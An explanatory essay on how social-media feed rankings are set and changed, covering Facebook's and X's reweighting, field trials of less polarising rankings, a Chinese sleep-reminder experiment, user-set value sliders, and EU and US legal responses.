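The company that runs a feed controls it most directly, because it sets the objective and can see the results. Users can only change the settings the company gives them or use other software to rearrange the posts it has selected. Courts and regulators can make a company offer users a choice, examine risks or pay for harm, but they rarely write ranking formulas.

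### Changes of objective at Facebook and X

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company was changing the News Feed's goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "meaningful social interactions", such as conversations between friends and relatives. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

A computer can't measure how meaningful a conversation is, so engineers again needed a proxy. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, by Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz (2021) of The Wall Street Journal, describes that proxy using leaked internal documents. A like earned a post 1 point, an emoji reaction or plain reshare 5, and a substantial comment 30. Facebook then applied multipliers based on how the people were connected. Before multipliers, four long comments from people insulting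 each other earned a post 120 points, more than the 100 points it would get from a hundred likes.

Facebook's own researchers warned of "unhealthy side effects" on political and news posts. Hagey and Horwitz also report that European political parties told Facebook they had made their posts more negative because the new ranking rewarded attacks. One Polish party's staff estimated that the negative share of their posts had risen from half to 80 per cent. If the parties were right, the new ranking affected what people wrote as well as what they saw.

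Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed. That is true, but the researchers' narrower complaint was that the formula rewarded posts the company didn't want. The documents are a selection that a former employee copied, so they are better evidence of what staff believed than of how large the effect was.

At least one correction to Facebook's news feed seems to have reduced side effects without making users less active. In *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus (2021) of The Washington Post reported that Facebook cut the weight of the angry emoji to zero in September 2020. According to Facebook's internal documents, users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing material, and were as active as before.

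X made a different kind of change in July 2026. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) reports Nikita Bier's explanation that the system had lacked data on which users follow each other. He said friends therefore appeared less often in people's replies, which came to feel like a battleground full of strangers. In August, after leaving his job as X's head of product, Bier told critics that X had given the reply prediction "a 15x boost" for friends' posts, and that this had cut ragebait to about a tenth of its previous level.

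This is an insider's claim about his own product. He did not define ragebait, and X did not respond to 404 Media's request for comment. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* says its writer's own feed suggested otherwise, though one person's feed proves little either way. The published code also fits the figure of 15 only loosely, because it raises the reply weight for friends' posts from 5 to 20, which adds 15 points but is a fourfold increase.

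The new weight helps only if friends quarrel less than strangers do. If one of the nurse's friends had written the post about the local quarrel, it would have scored 0.41 instead of 0.11, far above her sister's photograph.

### Trials of other rankings

Researchers have tested more deliberate alternatives, mostly without the companies' help. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), a study that *Science* published in 2025, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds on X. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

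The trial ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and the extension left the feed unchanged for the first three. In one experiment, with 727 people, it then moved hostile posts far down the feed for half of them. Their exposure to these posts fell by 91 per cent compared with the control group, and they afterwards rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). In a parallel experiment with 529 people, extra hostile posts made ratings 2.5 degrees colder.

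Both intervals come close to zero, but the two effects are in opposite directions, as expected if hostile posts cause the feeling. People also reported less anger and sadness while they scrolled, but not in the survey afterwards. Only about a quarter thought the extension had affected their experience, so few could have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

The trial detected no change in time spent, reposts or likes. But with only a few hundred participants, it could easily have missed a 1 or 2 per cent fall in viewing time, which would matter to a company.

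Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes a trial on Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. Researchers randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed them in chronological order. The third ranked very frequent posters lower, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive ones more likely.

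Compared with the chronological feed, engagement ranking raised moral outrage and political content by roughly 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it. It also led people to see their network as more hostile to the other party and to underestimate how inappropriate other users found toxic posts, but it did not significantly change what they posted, liked or shared.

Compared with the engagement feed, which the researchers had built to imitate X and Facebook, the third feed reduced toxic and outraged content, and its users enjoyed Bluesky more after the election. The chronological feed also exposed people to less contentious material, so part of the benefit may come from dropping engagement ranking rather than from limiting extreme users. Bluesky's users lean left, so the third feed might work differently elsewhere.

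The largest trial, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), compared five rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. It assigned 9,386 desktop users to one of these rankings or to the normal feed for up to six months from September 2024. Two raised posts that a classifier scored as "bridging", for example because they showed curiosity or compassion, and one of these two also lowered posts containing insults or outrage. A third showed posts that defied stereotypes about the parties, a fourth chose political posts likely to interest both sides, and the fifth added news from 95 credible sources with varied political leanings.

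Averaged over all five rankings, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, which the researchers equate to two and a half years of the usual American increase. Part of the narrowing came from people feeling less warmly towards their own party, rather than more warmly towards the other. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, so one result this strong could be chance. But all five rankings reduced polarisation, and Piccardi and colleagues had found an effect of similar size.

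Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The rise on X suggests that a company's existing ranking is not always the best even at keeping people on the site.

Users' experience got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index of four questions. Most of the decline came from the added news and the stereotype-defying posts, even though the news feed was one of the two rankings that significantly reduced polarisation on their own. The news feed also didn't leave people better informed, although news made up as much as 15 per cent of what they saw.

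All these effects may understate what a company could achieve, because the extension could not alter phone apps and nobody else's posts changed in response. Stray and colleagues expect that reaching phone apps and changing what people post would both add to the benefit. The benefit from changed posts is less certain, because some writers would adapt to a bridging classifier by learning to sound compassionate without being any fairer.

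### When a sleep reminder increased night use

A company can also keep the objective and add something to the feed that works against it. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to persuade people to stop watching late at night, using friendly clips, usually under 30 seconds long, in which 28 celebrities told viewers to go to bed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analysed data on 200,000 users, half of them from a randomly chosen group to whom the platform promoted the clips.

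The platform did this with one extra term in the ranking formula:

score = usual score + b, between 1 and 5 a.m., until the user has received one reminder

Each person therefore got at most one promoted clip. A typical feed holds about 400 videos a day, so the campaign changed at most one recommendation in 400 on the day the clip appeared, and a much smaller share over the whole week.

Total use in the promoted group rose by 2.18 per cent during the campaign, and use between 1 and 5 a.m. rose by 14.75 per cent. These averages include everyone in the group, though only 18 per cent received a reminder, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. Among people who got a reminder only because of the promotion, night use rose by an estimated 93 per cent. Night use was still 3.6 per cent higher eight weeks later.

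Luo and colleagues attribute this to what the recommender learned. Before the campaign, it rarely showed celebrity clips to some users who would have liked them, so it had little evidence of their interest. The promotion showed them one, and many watched it. The system recorded their interest and, at its next update, began to choose videos that suited them better. Users who watched the reminder to the end and then put down their phones would have been recorded in the same way as satisfied viewers.

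The content of later feeds supports this account. Over the next eight weeks, games' share of recommendations was about 4 per cent larger than in the control group's feeds, and the shares of anime and sport were also larger. In general, the categories that gained were those that fans of celebrity videos already tended to see. Viewing of live broadcasts, which a separate system handles, did not change.

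But the researchers inferred the learning from these patterns without observing the model being updated. They can't fully rule out that the celebrities served as advertising and made people like the app more. Their theory also predicts the largest shift among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates fit this prediction, but the differences between groups are too small to be statistically significant.

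Running the campaign again, but keeping responses to the reminders out of the training data, would test this explanation directly. If the explanation is right, night use should return to normal once the campaign ends. The first campaign also shows a weakness of impact penalties, since one that counted changed recommendations would have rated it almost harmless. Measurement needs to continue after a campaign ends, because the extra night use lasted for weeks afterward.

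### Letting users set the weights

Instead of choosing a better objective for everybody, a company could let each user choose. The obvious way is to ask which posts people want, but Milli's study suggests that this mostly removes the other side's posts. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, ask about values instead. They had GPT-4o read each post and score how strongly it expressed each of Schwartz's 19 values, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and a post's score is

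score = w₁ · v₁ + w₂ · v₂ + … + w₁₉ · v₁₉

where each v is the model's rating and each w is the user's weight.

Suppose the nurse sets caring to 1, tradition to 0.5 and dominance to −1. The photograph of her niece, rated 4 for caring and 2 for tradition, scores 5. A post urging the mayor to crush his opponents, rated 5 for dominance, scores −5. A football result expresses none of the values she weighted and scores 0. But a furious post about neglected patients, rated 6 for caring and 1 for dominance, also scores 5. The system breaks ties by keeping the platform's original order, so the furious post will probably appear above the photograph if it draws more replies.

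The model's ratings were reasonably accurate. On posts that several people had rated, they differed from the consensus by an average of 0.95 points, compared with 1.07 for a single human rater.

In the first experiment, 141 American users of X filled in a questionnaire about their values. Each then saw four pairs of feeds made from their own For You posts. One feed in each pair kept X's order, and the other ranked the posts by one value the person held strongly. Participants correctly chose which feed reflected that value more 76 per cent of the time, and 37 per cent got all four right, compared with about 6 per cent expected from guessing. They easily recognised feeds ranked by nature or caring, but identified feeds ranked by concern not to upset others no more often than they would have by chance.

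In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Everyone saw 19 sliders, but different groups could move at most one, two, three, four or five of them, or all 19. People who changed one slider later recognised their own feed 73 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for those who changed more than one. Some people who could move all 19 found the choice overwhelming, while others resented a limit of two or five.

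The 47 people who could move every slider set weights that had an average correlation of 0.39 with their questionnaire answers. These weights put posts in an order that had almost nothing in common with X's.

Asking whether people can recognise a feed's values is a weak test, because someone may see that a feed is full of tradition and still find it dull. The experiments also lasted only one session, so they can't show whether anybody would keep using such a feed. Because the slider settings are simply added together, users can't set conditions, such as wanting to see caring in political posts but not in advertisements. The score also rewards posts for expressing values, so a post that preaches about kindness will rank above a useful post that expresses none, such as a bus timetable.

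The sliders also work only on the posts the company supplies. In these experiments, those were about 200 to 270 posts that X's engagement ranking had already selected. A user who wants more humility can't get it from a slider if none of those posts shows any.

Epstein, who worked on this system and on the study showing that X's ranking conflicted with users' values, told 404 Media that "value echo chambers" were a frightening possibility. He guessed that many people care about seeing a variety of views, but said he had no data on it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far anyone can suppress a value, or mixing in widely appreciated posts that express opposing values, though either remedy would reduce the control that the sliders give users.

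Such a feed serves the user's values, within those limits, but doesn't hold them. The language model represents those values about as well as a human rater does. If the nurse's son moves her caring slider to −1, the system will move the photograph of her niece down the feed just as efficiently, and nothing in it will prevent this. GPT-4o only supplies the ratings, so even if it held values, the formula would still apply the user's weights.

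### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, they must assess the systemic risks that come from their design, including their recommender systems. The risks include harm to public debate and elections, to minors, and to people's physical and mental wellbeing. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce these risks and pay for an independent audit. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

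The Act also requires these platforms to offer at least one version of each feed that doesn't rely on a profile of the user. That version could list posts chronologically or by overall popularity. In October 2025, a court in Amsterdam found that Meta had made the option too hard to find on Facebook and Instagram and that the apps kept returning people to the profiled feed. It ordered Meta to preserve users' choice of feed. Meta said it would appeal and argued that EU regulators, not national courts, should settle such questions.

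How much it helps to give people a lasting choice over their feed's ranking depends partly on when they get it. Gauthier and colleagues found that turning on X's ranking raised engagement, which gives a company a reason to make it the default. They also found that turning it off had no significant effect on the opinions of people who were used to it.

Researchers have a right to some of the platforms' data, which could replace the browser extensions that limited many studies to desktop computers. But companies have resisted giving them access. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, and X challenged the fine in court. Two months earlier, the Commission had issued preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok, also over researchers' access to data. Meta denied any breach, and TikTok said the demands conflicted with EU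 privacy law.

In February 2026, the Commission issued preliminary findings on TikTok's design, objecting to its endless scrolling, autoplaying videos, push notifications and highly personalised recommender. It said that TikTok had not properly assessed how these features might harm users and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night. It considered the existing screen-time reminders too easy to dismiss, and suggested changes including effective screen-time breaks, especially at night, and a different recommender.

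TikTok called this account of its platform false and said it would contest the findings. The findings are preliminary, so TikTok can reply or offer changes before the Commission rules. They came two years after the investigation opened.

The Chinese experiment suggests that remedies can have side effects too. A regulator that orders night-time reminders and checks only that the app shows them could increase night use. It would have to ask for evidence of how the reminders affect use over months.

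### American lawsuits over design

In the United States, a federal law known as Section 230 generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Thousands of families, school districts and states have therefore sued over features that the companies designed themselves, such as endless scrolling and notifications.

In the first of these cases to reach a jury in Los Angeles, a young woman claimed that such features had made her dependent on social media as a child and damaged her mental health. Snap and TikTok settled with her before the trial on undisclosed terms. In March 2026, the jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million in total, most of it from Meta. Both companies planned to appeal, and Google said YouTube was a streaming service, not a social network. The same week, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading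 the public about children's safety on its platforms. Meta said it would appeal that verdict too.

It is unclear how far this approach can apply to ranking. A court can separate endless scrolling from the posts that people scroll through, but ranking consists of choosing posts. American companies also argue that choosing posts is speech protected by the Constitution. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court agreed that a platform expresses itself when it compiles a feed according to its own standards. It did not decide whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to users' behaviour.

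The more a company describes its feed as a neutral reflection of what users do, the weaker its claim to be expressing something and so to be protected as a speaker. Saying that the ranking reflects its own values strengthens that claim, but then the company can no longer describe the results as the users' doing.

### Reach, cost and the choice of values

| Who acts | What they can reach | What it costs | Who decides which values count |
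|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Every user's feed and, through it, what people write | Small gains or losses of viewing time in trials, and sometimes a worse experience | Managers, within commercial limits |
| The user | The order of posts that the company has already selected | Effort, and perhaps fewer opposing views | The user, from a list and labels that others made |
| Courts and regulators | Defaults, duties to measure, and some harms to people outside the platform | Years of proceedings, and the risk of official pressure on speech | Legislators, officials, judges and juries |

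The shopkeepers who lose trade because of quarrels on the app have no feed to adjust, so the nurse's sliders can't help them. The company could, but it would earn nothing from doing so. The European Act comes closest to protecting them because it covers harm to public debate whether or not the people affected have accounts, but lost trade in one town would hardly count as a systemic risk.

Cost is a weaker objection than companies might suggest, because better rankings changed daily use by less than half a minute on each platform in the trials. Across a billion users, that could still add up to a lot of advertising revenue, so a company that answers to shareholders may refuse a change its users would barely notice. A legal duty on all large platforms would at least remove the fear of losing users to a rival with angrier posts in its feed.

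Deciding which values count is harder, because every ranking in these trials favours somebody's idea of a good feed. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* reports an experiment in which a bridging algorithm sometimes brought liberals and conservatives closer together, while another, designed to draw on collective intelligence, made their factual judgements more accurate. Agreement and accuracy are both sensible goals, but someone has to choose between them when a ranking can't deliver both.

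Piccardi's team tried to limit this power by moving posts without deleting any. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that they were wary of concerns about censorship. But moving a post so far down the feed that nobody sees it has much the same effect as deleting it. A government could also use the same classifier to demote its critics. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recognise the risk that a platform or a government could use their method to force values on a population.

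It therefore seems safer for public authorities to require companies to measure their feeds' effects, give outsiders access to their data and let users make a lasting choice of feed than to specify which values a feed should promote. The company would still set the default ranking, and most people never change a default. But a regulator can make the company publish the default's effects on users and the people around them, so that users can argue about it with the same evidence as the company.
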